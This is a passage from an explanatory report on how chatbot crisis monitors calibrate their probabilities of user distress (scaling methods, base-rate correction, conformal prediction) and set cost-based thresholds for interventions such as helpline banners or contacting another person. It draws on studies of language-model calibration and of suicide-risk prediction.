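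An average can also hide errors about a group of users. Suppose 500 adults and 500 teenagers all score 0.2, and 50 of the adults and 150 of the teenagers are in crisis. The ECE is zero because 200 of the 1,000 users are in crisis, which matches the score. But the score is double the adults' true rate of 10% and a third below the teenagers' rate of 30%. Detecting this requires measuring calibration separately for each group, with enough labelled cases from each. People with a mental health diagnosis are an obvious group to check, since the language models that Lubrano and colleagues tested inferred their emotions less accurately.

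### How well calibrated language models are

Studies of language models usually compare a model's confidence in the answers it gave with how often those answers were right. Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, did this for open models on EmoScene, a collection of 4,731 short scenes that GPT-4o wrote and three annotators labelled for eight emotions. The models answered yes or no to whether the main character felt each emotion. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its answer (token-level confidence) and a rating from 1 to 5 that the model wrote out (verbal confidence).

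Mean token-level confidence was between 0.92 and 0.998, depending on the model, but only 71% to 84% of answers were correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from about 0.15 to 0.23. Most of the gap between confidence and accuracy came from the highest-confidence answers, so acting only on those would not have removed the overconfidence. The average scene had 1.77 of the eight emotions, so answering "no" every time would have been right 78% of the time, and some of the models did worse than that with near-total confidence.

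Verbal confidence showed a different error, with two models rating their confidence too low. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B's ratings averaged 0.47, though 84% of its answers were right, and Qwen2.5 7B's averaged 0.43, with 76% right. Mistral Nemo's ratings were close to its accuracy. The wording of the original scale may explain part of the gap. A rating of 1 meant there were almost no clues about the emotion, and 5 meant the emotion was explicit, so a model could reasonably give a low rating to a correct "no".

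These are small models from 2024. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) included newer models and still found poor calibration. They had eight models rate texts from 0 to 100 on 14 constructs, including politeness, hate speech and three dimensions of emotion. A rating counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5-nano to 0.54 for Ministral-8B. On the emotional dimensions, GPT-5-nano's ECE was 0.24 for how positive or negative a text was, 0.45 for how much control it conveyed and 0.49 for how calm or excited it was.

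Picking the most capable model would not have helped. GPT-5-mini's ranking of the texts was closest to people's, but its verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.47. Keeping only the confident ratings did not help either. Wang and colleagues used statements by the US central bank to estimate how closely the bank's stance followed inflation. Human labels gave a coefficient of 0.086, and GPT-5-nano's ratings gave 0.048. Dropping every rating with a confidence of 90 or less moved the estimate further from the human figure, to 0.026.

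Studies conflict on whether to use a model's token probabilities or the confidence it states in words. Token probabilities gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in Wang and colleagues' audit, 0.18. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the stated confidence of models such as GPT-4 was often better calibrated than their internal probabilities. A designer has to measure the calibration of both kinds of confidence on the model and task at hand.

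Newer models have improved on at least one related skill. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for how well its wording conveyed the likelihood of an event. Most other models did poorly, and no model scored above 0.40 on tasks about conveying uncertainty. That study tested how models communicate probabilities they already have, which is easier than estimating the probability that a stranger is in crisis. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average ECE of 12.2% on ordinary classification tasks. A small additional model that learned to correct the confidence reduced the ECE to 4.5%. Adding labelled examples to the prompt generally raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce ECE.

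### Calibration on distress and suicide risk

*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest ECE for text about distress, 0.0033. Its classifier combines three language models to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. But each post's label came from the forum where it appeared, so a score of 0.8 for depression means an 80% chance that the post came from a depression forum, whose members may or may not be depressed.

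The team also showed how easily a test can overstate a classifier's performance. Their dataset included 113,081 altered copies of posts, added to enlarge the training data. After an ordinary random split, 50.2% of the test records were either copies of training records or the originals from which training records had been copied. Searching for similar wording missed many of these pairs, so the researchers traced each copy to its source and kept related records on the same side of the split. They measured the ECE of 0.0033 on this stricter split.

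Even so, the result didn't carry over to other data. The combined scores were not extreme enough on the team's own data and too extreme on a separate Reddit collection. A correction fitted to the first collection would have made the scores more extreme, and therefore worse on the second. Both collections came from Reddit, and private conversations with a chatbot probably differ from them more than they differ from each other.

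A high score can also reflect something other than the risk a monitor is meant to estimate. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from a suicide forum on four levels of severity and compared the grades with the output of commercial moderation tools. OpenAI's tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, but too often put posts in the most severe category. OpenAI built it to detect content that breaks a policy, so its self-harm score is not a probability of an imminent suicide attempt.

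### Refitting the scores

A designer can often correct a poorly calibrated classifier without retraining it. Using held-out data (labelled cases that the classifier did not learn from), the designer finds a rule that converts the raw scores into better probabilities, then applies the rule to the scores for new messages.

Temperature scaling is the simplest rule. It works on log odds, z = ln[p / (1 − p)], which are zero for a score of 0.5 and grow as the score approaches 1. The designer divides z by a number T, the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

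new score = σ(z / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The designer chooses the value of T that makes the held-out labels most probable. Scores move towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from it if T is below 1. With T = 2.7, a score of 0.95 has log odds of 2.94, and dividing these by T gives 1.09, which corresponds to a new score of 0.75.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) applied temperature scaling to language models that moderate content. All the general-purpose models were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. At 9.0, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.58. Fitting one temperature per model reduced expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Scaling did not change how the messages ranked, so a monitor that flagged the top 1% would still flag the same messages and miss the same users. A monitor that acts at a fixed score, such as 0.9, will act less often after scaling, and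 its designer will have to choose the threshold again.

Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If only 10% of the messages that score 0.6 are crises, no temperature will bring that score down to 0.1. Platt scaling can, because it has a second number:

new score = σ(a × z + b)

The designer fits a and b together on the held-out data. The factor a stretches or shrinks the log odds, and the offset b shifts them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

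Isotonic regression can fit a curve of almost any shape, as long as the curve never falls as the score rises. The designer sorts the held-out cases by score and calculates the observed frequency of crisis at each score. Wherever the frequency falls as the score rises, the designer merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their combined frequency, repeating this until the frequencies never fall. Suppose 100 messages score 0.6, 100 score 0.7 and 100 score 0.8, and the shares from users in crisis are 30%, 50% and 40%. The last two groups merge, so a score of 0.6 becomes 0.30, while 0.7 and 0.8 both become 0.45. The method needs more data than the other two and may fit chance patterns in a small sample.

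Wang and colleagues compared these methods, fitting each one separately for every dataset. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini's verbal confidence, averaged over nine datasets.

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.485 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.256 | 0.249 |
| Platt scaling | 0.031 | 0.157 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.026 | 0.162 |

The researchers nevertheless prefer temperature scaling because Platt scaling squeezes the scores into a narrow range around the base rate, which they regard as a loss of information. Their figures don't support this preference. Temperature scaling achieved a Brier score of 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for every case, so it probably squeezed the scores too, but towards 0.5. Platt scaling also keeps the scores in order as long as a is positive. If it returns nearly the same probability for every case, the raw confidence probably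 contained little information, and rescaling can't add information that the classifier did not extract from the text.

All three methods assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), a fitted correction is likely to stay reliable only on new data from the same distribution. A designer will therefore have to recheck the fit after release, as users and their language change.

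### Correcting for a different base rate

Crises are much rarer in real use than in the laboratory, which is the most predictable difference between the two. Designers often train on balanced data, half crisis and half not, because a classifier learns little from a handful of positive examples. The classifier's scores then reflect a population in which half of all users are in crisis.

The correction uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. The designer converts the score to odds, divides by the odds of crisis in the training data, and multiplies by the odds of crisis in use:

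new odds = [score / (1 − score)] × [odds of crisis in use ÷ odds of crisis in training]

Krishnan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that more than 1.2 million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a service with 800 million weekly users, that would be 0.15%. The odds of crisis are then 0.0015 ÷ 0.9985, or about 0.0015, compared with 1 in balanced training data. A score of 0.9 from a classifier trained on balanced data corresponds to odds of 9. Multiplying these by 0.0015 adjusts for the lower rate in use and gives odds of 0.0135, which is a probability of about 1.3%. A score of 0.99 becomes 13%, and a message would have to score 0.9985 before crisis was as likely as not.

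In log odds, this correction is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −6.5. The designer calculates b from the two base rates instead of fitting it, so the correction doesn't need labelled cases from real use. This helps because a random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 15 in crisis.

The correction assumes that the scores were calibrated on the balanced data and that only the proportions of the two classes have changed. People in crisis must write to the chatbot as the people in the crisis half of the training data wrote, and everyone else must write as the other half did. If the non-crisis half came from cheerful posts about sport, the classifier will have learned only to distinguish those posts from despairing ones. It will then also give a score of 0.9 to many real users who are not in crisis, such as novelists, worried friends and people venting after a bad day. If that score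 is only three times as common among people in crisis as among others, rather than nine times, the probability of crisis is 0.45%, not 1.3%.

The base rate is an estimate. OpenAI counted users whose conversations contained explicit signs of crisis, which leaves out anyone in crisis who gave none. If the true rate were twice as high, the 1.3% would become 2.6%. The base rate also refers to users over a week, so the share of individual messages that show a crisis must be much lower. A designer also cannot take the rate from a research dataset. In Krishnan and colleagues' data, 41% of posts fall in the most severe category, and the researchers warn against using that mix to predict how many alerts a platform would see.

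Skipping this step can cause large errors. In the heart-failure study, models trained with strong rebalancing systematically overestimated the risk of death. Their calibration intercepts, which measure the overall error in the log odds, ranged from −1.00 to −1.91. Correcting the worst of these would require dividing the predicted odds by almost seven. Recalibration and weaker rebalancing both improved the results.

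### Replacing the score with a set of labels

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even for a badly calibrated classifier. Instead of one label with a probability, it returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, where the designer chooses α. This probability is called the coverage. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which has three steps:

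1. For each of n held-out cases, compute a non-conformity score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier considered the correct label unlikely.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
3. For a new message, include every label whose non-conformity score is at or below the threshold.

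With 99 held-out cases and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new message includes every label that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. For "I'm just tired of everything", the classifier might give 0.50 to "tired", 0.30 to "depressed", 0.17 to "suicidal" and 0.03 to "content", so the set would contain the first three.

The proof assumes only that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (Yu, Long and Tang, 2025) gives a short version. It adds the new message's non-conformity score for its correct label, which is unknown, to the 99 known scores. Since every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any position from 1st to 100th. It has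 a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no higher than the threshold and the set contains the correct label. If no two scores are equal, coverage also can't exceed 1 − α by more than 1 / (n + 1).

The guarantee does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier can meet it by returning large sets of labels, or in the extreme case every label, which gives the monitor no information. The guarantee does require the held-out messages to be exchangeable with new ones, which is a demanding assumption. For example, messages collected from adult volunteers last year are not exchangeable with messages from teenagers tonight. Some shields use conformal thresholds to decide which actions to block, and they depend on similar assumptions.

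### Coverage is an average over users

The 90% coverage guarantee applies on average over random new users and random held-out samples, not to any particular person. When crises are rare, it could therefore be useless for detecting them. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, a monitor that always returns the single label "not in crisis" has 99.85% coverage. It meets even a 95% guarantee but misses every user in crisis.

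Campos and colleagues describe a method for requiring coverage within each class, which computes a separate threshold for each label from the held-out cases with that label. With 95% coverage for the crisis class, the prediction set includes "crisis" for at least 95% of users with that label. If the monitor acts whenever "crisis" is in the set, it misses at most 5% of users labeled "crisis".

This requires a large sample and can cause many false alarms. A 95% threshold for the crisis class needs at least 19 held-out crisis cases, which would take a random sample of about 12,700 users. The prediction sets may also include "crisis" for many people who are not in crisis. If that happened for 20% of those users, only about one intervention in 140 would reach someone in crisis.

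A designer can set separate thresholds for groups in the same way, for example for teenagers and adults. But Campos and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to guarantee useful sets with 90% coverage for each individual. Almost every conversation is unique, so the designer can't use the held-out data to measure how often a given label is correct for that exact conversation. The overall guarantee could still hold if coverage were 60% for some kinds of user, as long as higher coverage for others, such as 95%, offset it.

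### When annotators disagree about the label

The guarantee also depends on the labels in the held-out data. Annotators often disagree, and designers usually keep only the majority label. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) showed that calibrating on these labels makes the prediction sets too small.

Suppose six of ten readers label each of 100 held-out messages "distressed" and the other four label it "tired". The classifier accurately assigns these labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The majority vote labels every message "distressed", so every non-conformity score is 0.4. The threshold is therefore 0.4, and a new message of this kind gets a prediction set containing only "distressed". Coverage is 100% when measured against majority votes, but true coverage is 60% if "distressed" is correct for only 60% of such messages.

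Stutz and colleagues confirmed the effect on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. Sets calibrated to cover 95% of the majority labels covered far fewer of the true ones. They then used photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists had often disagreed. Sets calibrated on majority labels for 72% coverage fell short by about 10% on average when compared with the full range of expert opinion.

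Their fix, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces the vote by picking a label at random for each held-out case, in proportion to the annotators' opinions. The designer then continues as usual. In the example, about 40 of the 100 messages now get the label "tired", with a non-conformity score of 0.6. The threshold for 90% coverage rises to 0.6, so new messages of this kind get both labels.

With one label drawn per case, the guarantee remains 1 − α, but the threshold depends partly on which labels happen to be drawn. Drawing several labels per case reduces this variation, but it repeats each case, which breaks exchangeability. The guarantee that Stutz and colleagues can prove then falls to 1 − 2α, or 90% instead of 95% for α = 5%. In their experiments, coverage still stayed close to 1 − α. They also offer a version that recovers almost the full guarantee by setting aside a further part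 of the held-out data.

The repaired guarantee covers the labels annotators would give, each weighted by the share of annotators who would give it. Stutz and colleagues say that nothing stronger is possible without labels from the true distribution. For skin disease, getting a true label might require an invasive test. For a user's feelings, the nearest substitute is a first-party label, and a designer who has such labels can calibrate on them directly.

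*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that returns a set of probability distributions over the labels. The set can distinguish two reasons for doubt. If every distribution gives "suicidal" about 50%, readers would be split over the message. If the distributions range from 5% to 95%, the classifier has not learned to classify it. A monitor might reasonably ask the user a question in the first case and refer the message to a human reviewer in the second.

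### A test on recorded speech

Prediction sets for emotions can be large. Yu and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognise six emotions in recordings of ten actors. The networks were right only 32% to 43% of the time on new recordings from the same collection. Conformal prediction still achieved the promised coverage, but at the 90% level the sets contained an average of about 4 to 4.5 of the six emotions. A set such as "angry, sad, frustrated or neutral" gives a monitor little basis for a decision.

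The researchers also calibrated on these recordings and tested on a different collection, in which two actresses speak fixed sentences. The calibration and test recordings were no longer exchangeable, and the standard method's coverage fell below its target. Yu and colleagues propose an extension that needs exchangeability only within small batches, and it reached the target in their experiment. Their proof requires that the expected value of a running quantity never rise from one batch to the next. They define this quantity so that it can't fall below 1, but leave out that floor when they calculate the expected value. With the floor included, the expected value can rise, so the proof does not establish the coverage they claim.

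## Setting the rule for intervening on one estimate

Even with a well-calibrated probability of crisis, the designer needs a rule for deciding when the monitor should intervene. The usual rule is a threshold, which the designer can derive from how harmful it would be to miss a crisis and how harmful it would be to intervene when there is none.

### The cost threshold

Let C_false be the cost of intervening when the user is not in crisis, and C_miss the cost of staying silent when the user is. If the probability of crisis is p, intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Intervening is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

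p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should intervene whenever p is above 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the designer can measure them in any unit.

Doctors have long reasoned this way. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from the risks and benefits of a test and a treatment. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a test is asking the user directly. In machine learning, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) showed how to make optimal decisions when different errors carry different penalties, and warned against economically incoherent penalties.

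C_miss is the harm that the intervention would have prevented, which is usually much less than the harm of the crisis itself. Suppose a death counts as 1,000,000 units and a helpline banner prevents one death for every 5,000 people in crisis who see it. C_miss for the banner is then about 200 units. A designer who mistakenly enters the full 1,000,000 will conclude that almost everyone should see the banner, and that almost everyone's relatives should be called.

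### A ladder of interventions

Each intervention needs its own threshold because interventions differ in both the harm they do when needless and the harm of omitting them when needed. The table gives invented values for these harms for four steps, in units of the irritation that one needless banner causes. Each row counts only what the step adds to the steps above it.

| Intervention | C_false | C_miss | Threshold |
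|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Direct question about suicide | 5 | 245 | 2% |
| Changed reply | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Contact with another person | 400 | 600 | 40% |

The user who typed "I'm just tired of everything" had a 17% probability of crisis when the monitor used a likelihood ratio of ten. At these thresholds, the user would get a banner, a question and a more careful reply, but nobody would contact a relative. If the true ratio is twenty, the probability is 29% and the right actions are the same. If it is five, the probability is 9% and the monitor should not have made the reply more careful. An error in the observation model therefore affects the decision only when it moves the probability across a threshold.

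Chatbot companies already use all four steps. The broad triggers for Anthropic's helpline banner make sense because an unnecessary banner does little harm. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a language model played a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked her directly about suicidal intent in their first response. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changing replies by moving sensitive conversations to safer models.

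OpenAI's top step, Trusted Contact, reduces the harm of a false alarm in several ways. The user chooses the contact, human reviewers check the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and the notice gives only a general reason for concern, without chat details. A lower C_false justifies a lower threshold, so a discreet notice to a chosen friend can go out on weaker evidence than a call to the police. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

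None of these companies has published how it weighs misses against false alarms when setting its thresholds. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI acknowledges that its alerts to parents may include false alarms but says it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. This suggests that OpenAI considers a miss worse than a false alarm, but its threshold could still be 40% or 1%. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported missed alerts despite this stated preference.

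Experts may also disagree about how bad each error would be. According to OpenAI, clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. A designer should therefore try a range of plausible weights for the errors and see how much the thresholds change.

### What a label throws away

Many systems convert the probability to a label such as "distressed" before anything else happens, so the people who use these systems no longer have a probability to compare with four thresholds.

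Suppose a small mental health service has 1,000 users. The monitor gives 940 of them a 0.1% probability of crisis, 50 of them 4%, and 10 of them 60%. If these probabilities are calibrated, about nine users are in crisis, with one in the first group, two in the second and six in the third. Under the thresholds above, the 50 users at 4% should get a banner and a question, and the 10 at 60% should get all four steps.

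Now suppose the classifier labels users "distressed" only if their probability is above 50%. The other 990 users are all labeled "not distressed", and on average 0.3% of them are in crisis. That is below even the banner's threshold, so none of them gets any help. The 50 users at 4%, two of whom are in crisis, no longer get the banner and question, which had a net benefit of 600 units for the group.

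Lowering the cut-off to 2% raises the total loss to 2,900 units. The label now covers 60 users, of whom 13% are in crisis on average. All 60 get a changed reply, including the 50 who should not, and nobody is contacted about the 10 users at 60%, because 13% is far below the 40% threshold. A single cut-off can match only one of the four thresholds, so the monitor should keep the probability until it chooses an action.

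### Alarms about a rare state

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of such users (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 99% of the others (its specificity). Applied to a million users, it would give these results:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
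|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor intervenes | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Monitor stays silent | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, or about 12%, are right. This share is the positive predictive value. It is low because people who are not in crisis outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a 1% error rate among them produces many false alarms. At the same accuracy, the predictive value falls to about 4% if we count messages instead of users, using OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

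Given the harms listed in the ladder, a predictive value of 12% is high enough to justify a banner, a question or a changed reply, but not contacting another person. Raising it to 40% without missing more users would require a specificity of about 99.8%, which means cutting false alarms by four-fifths.

The 12% is also an average over everyone the monitor flags. Some of those users might have an 80% probability of crisis and many others only 2%. The 10% threshold applies to each user's own probability, so an average above it doesn't justify changing the reply to every flagged user.

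OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote to its estimates: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." Recall is another word for sensitivity. The company compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The rarity of crises also makes the 0.15% uncertain. The monitor in the example would flag 1.1% of users, so a company that counted its alarms would estimate more than seven times the true number of people in crisis. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures, and that later figures may not be comparable. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 data, by then nearly a year old, for its estimate of more than a million users a week.

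*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of a different service, found a much higher predictive value. It audited conversations with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model acting as a judge had flagged all six and five others, so 6 of its 11 flags (55%) were correct.

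The judge was slightly more accurate than the monitor in the example, but most of the difference in predictive value comes from the base rate, which was 1% rather than 0.15%. At ChatGPT's rate, the judge's predictive value would be about 15%. The 55% is also very uncertain because it comes from 11 alarms, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 83%. Stamatis and colleagues chose a setting that favoured recall over precision because clinicians would review whatever the judge flagged.

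### Predictive value in clinical suicide-risk models

Psychiatrists have argued over low predictive values for years. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most had good overall accuracy, but most had a predictive value of 1% or less for death by suicide. The review concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

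Predictive value depends heavily on which event the model predicts. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018), a model ranked mental health patients by risk. Of those in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died by suicide. A monitor's designer also has to choose which event an alarm should predict, because an alarm can be right about a user's present suicidal thoughts and wrong about a later attempt.

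Newer models have the same problem. Spittal and colleagues estimated predictive values of 6% for suicide and 16–17% for hospital-treated self-harm, at the base rates in the studies they pooled. Predictive values are higher in groups at higher risk. For example, with a likelihood ratio of ten, they are 17% for suicide and 66% for repeated self-harm in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm. The researchers still judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

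*Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (2026) reports predictive values of 23–27%, but its models detected only 30–34% of the adolescents who had attempted suicide. The researchers set the thresholds, between 0.13 and 0.16, to maximise the F1 score. Under the cost rule, those thresholds would be right only if missing a suicidal adolescent were about five to seven times as bad as a false alarm. Maximising the F1 score leaves that ratio implicit, and few people would defend one so low for a minor intervention such as a banner.

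A low predictive value can still be high enough to justify intervening. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) calculated how accurate a model must be to justify two interventions. One was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which reduces suicide attempts by 17% and costs $96 a year. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, which reduces them by 53% and costs $1,088. They counted an intervention as worthwhile if it cost at most $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

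The calls were worthwhile if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, and therapy if at least 1.7% would. At those rates, the calls prevent between one and two attempts per 1,000 patients flagged, and therapy prevents about eight. Several existing models exceed these thresholds. The calculation includes money and patients' time, but no separate harm from being wrongly flagged as suicidal.

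Spittal and colleagues object that such a programme leaves out most of the people who need it, because a model that flags only the highest scores detects fewer than half of later cases. The cost-effectiveness figures support this objection. Ross and colleagues estimate that, with a model of 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the calls would reduce suicide deaths from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 people a year, or by about 3%. The calls could be well worth their cost even if the programme prevented very few deaths. A designer who promises safety also has to account for the other 97% of deaths, which the cost rule doesn't cover.

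The cost rule also requires calibrated probabilities, but *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) criticises many earlier reviews of such models for not mentioning calibration. A monitor's task is easier than that of these clinical models in one respect, because it has to recognise a present state rather than predict a future event.

### What the promise is about

The cost rule minimises expected cost without limiting the number of misses. A chance constraint sets a limit, but its effect depends on how the designer defines the bad event.

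Consider the promise that at most 1% of users are both in crisis and unaided. If 0.15% of users are in crisis, a company can keep this promise by never intervening. Now consider the promise that at most 5% of users in crisis are unaided. A company that never intervenes breaks it completely, because it leaves 100% of them unaided. The two promises are related by

P(in crisis and unaided) = base rate × miss rate

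With a base rate of 0.15%, a miss rate of 5% means 0.0075% of all users, or 75 in a million, are in crisis and unaided. To express the second promise in the form of the first, a designer would have to set δ at 0.0075%, which is more than a hundred times stricter than 1%.

The next table applies three promises to a monitor that never intervenes, the one with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and one that always intervenes.

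| Promise | Never intervenes | 90% / 99% monitor | Always intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of all users are in crisis and unaided | Kept (0.15%) | Kept (0.015%) | Kept (0%) |
| At most 5% of users in crisis are unaided | Broken (100%) | Broken (10%) | Kept (0%) |
| At most 1% of users not in crisis get an intervention | Kept (0%) | Kept (1%) | Broken (100%) |

All three monitors meet the first promise, so a user can't tell from it which one is running. A limit on the miss rate rules out a monitor that never intervenes but allows one that interrupts everyone. The designer needs the second and third promises together to rule out both.

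The Ash audit shows how much the wording matters. Its random sample of 600 conversations included six at-risk ones, and all six received crisis resources. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of all conversations are at risk and lack resources. But only about 1% of conversations are at risk, so a rate of 0.5% would mean missing half of them. Among at-risk conversations alone, six successes out of six are compatible with a miss rate as high as 46%.

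The larger part of the audit covered 20,000 conversations and found three in which the user received no crisis resources, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent. Those three are 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged (the rate the researchers emphasise), and 3.75% of the 80 cases that clinicians confirmed after Ash's separate safety classifier had missed them. Only the last rate is limited to people who were at risk and depended on the chatbot itself to respond.

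### Users, affected users and groups

A designer can also apply the 1% limit to each user separately, based on that user's probability of crisis, p. If the monitor doesn't intervene, the probability that the user is in crisis and unaided is p. The limit therefore requires an intervention whenever p is above 1%, the same threshold the cost rule gives when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This is much stricter than a 1% average over all users, which would let the company offset one user's 60% against thousands of users at 0.1%.

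Even so, a limit for each user does not control the miss rate. In the service with 1,000 users, the monitor would help all users with estimates of 4% or 60% and none with estimates of 0.1%. About one of the nine users in crisis is in that last group, so the miss rate would be roughly 10%.

Limiting the miss rate can force the monitor to act on very weak evidence. Suppose the same service promises to contact a relative or friend of at least 95% of users in crisis. If it does this for every user whose estimated chance of crisis is 4% or 60%, it reaches only 89% of those in crisis. To reach 95%, it must also do so for about 490 of the users at 0.1%. It would then contact someone about more than half of its users, nearly all of whom are not in crisis, and would in effect treat a missed crisis as 999 times as bad as a needless call. Under the cost rule, it would contact someone about only the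 10 users at 60% and would miss a third of those in crisis.

A promise about the miss rate should therefore specify the intervention. A service may reasonably aim to show a banner to 95% of users in crisis, even if it could not reasonably contact the families of 95% of them.

An overall miss rate, like an average calibration error, can hide poor performance on one group. Suppose 950 of 1,000 users in crisis write in English and 50 write in other languages. If the monitor misses 28 of the English writers and 22 of the others, its overall miss rate is 5%, but it misses 44% of the users who don't write in English.

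Differences this large occur in practice. A 2021 study, reported by the medical news site MDedge, examined two models that predicted suicide after outpatient visits. One had a sensitivity of 41% for White patients, 7% for American Indian and Alaskan Native patients and 3% for Black patients. Yates Coley, who led the study, said that nobody can know whether a model will be useful or harmful until someone evaluates it.

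Models can also differ in how well they perform within one group. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two published models on 16,835 adult patients. They measured how often a patient who later attempted suicide scored higher than one who did not, where 50% is chance. One model achieved 81% and the other 68%, barely better than the existing screening method's 66%. To protect a particular group, a designer has to limit the monitor's miss rate within that group and test the monitor on the group's members.

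### The case for intervening cheaply and often

For interventions that are least harmful when unneeded, the rule favours acting on slight evidence. Recognising distress may not be the main obstacle to helping users. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but frequently poor at referring users to resources. An automatic banner listing those resources would fill that gap without a better classifier.

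By the same argument, some kinds of help don't need a monitor. If the threshold for an intervention is below the base rate, the rule triggers it even when the monitor has no information about the user. At a base rate of 0.15%, this happens when a miss is more than about 666 times as bad as a false alarm. A small permanent link to a helpline could well meet that condition, and it would also reach people whose messages show no sign of crisis. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals give every patient treated for self-harm a needs assessment and aftercare, instead of selecting patients by predicted risk.

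### The harms of false alarms

Frequent intervention has less obvious harms, which the simple rule ignores if the designer treats each alarm separately. One is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many false alarms start to ignore them. If repeated needless banners halve the chance that a user in crisis will call the helpline, the banner's C_miss falls from 199 to about 100 and its threshold doubles to 1%. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their helpline features but don't say how often users act on them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

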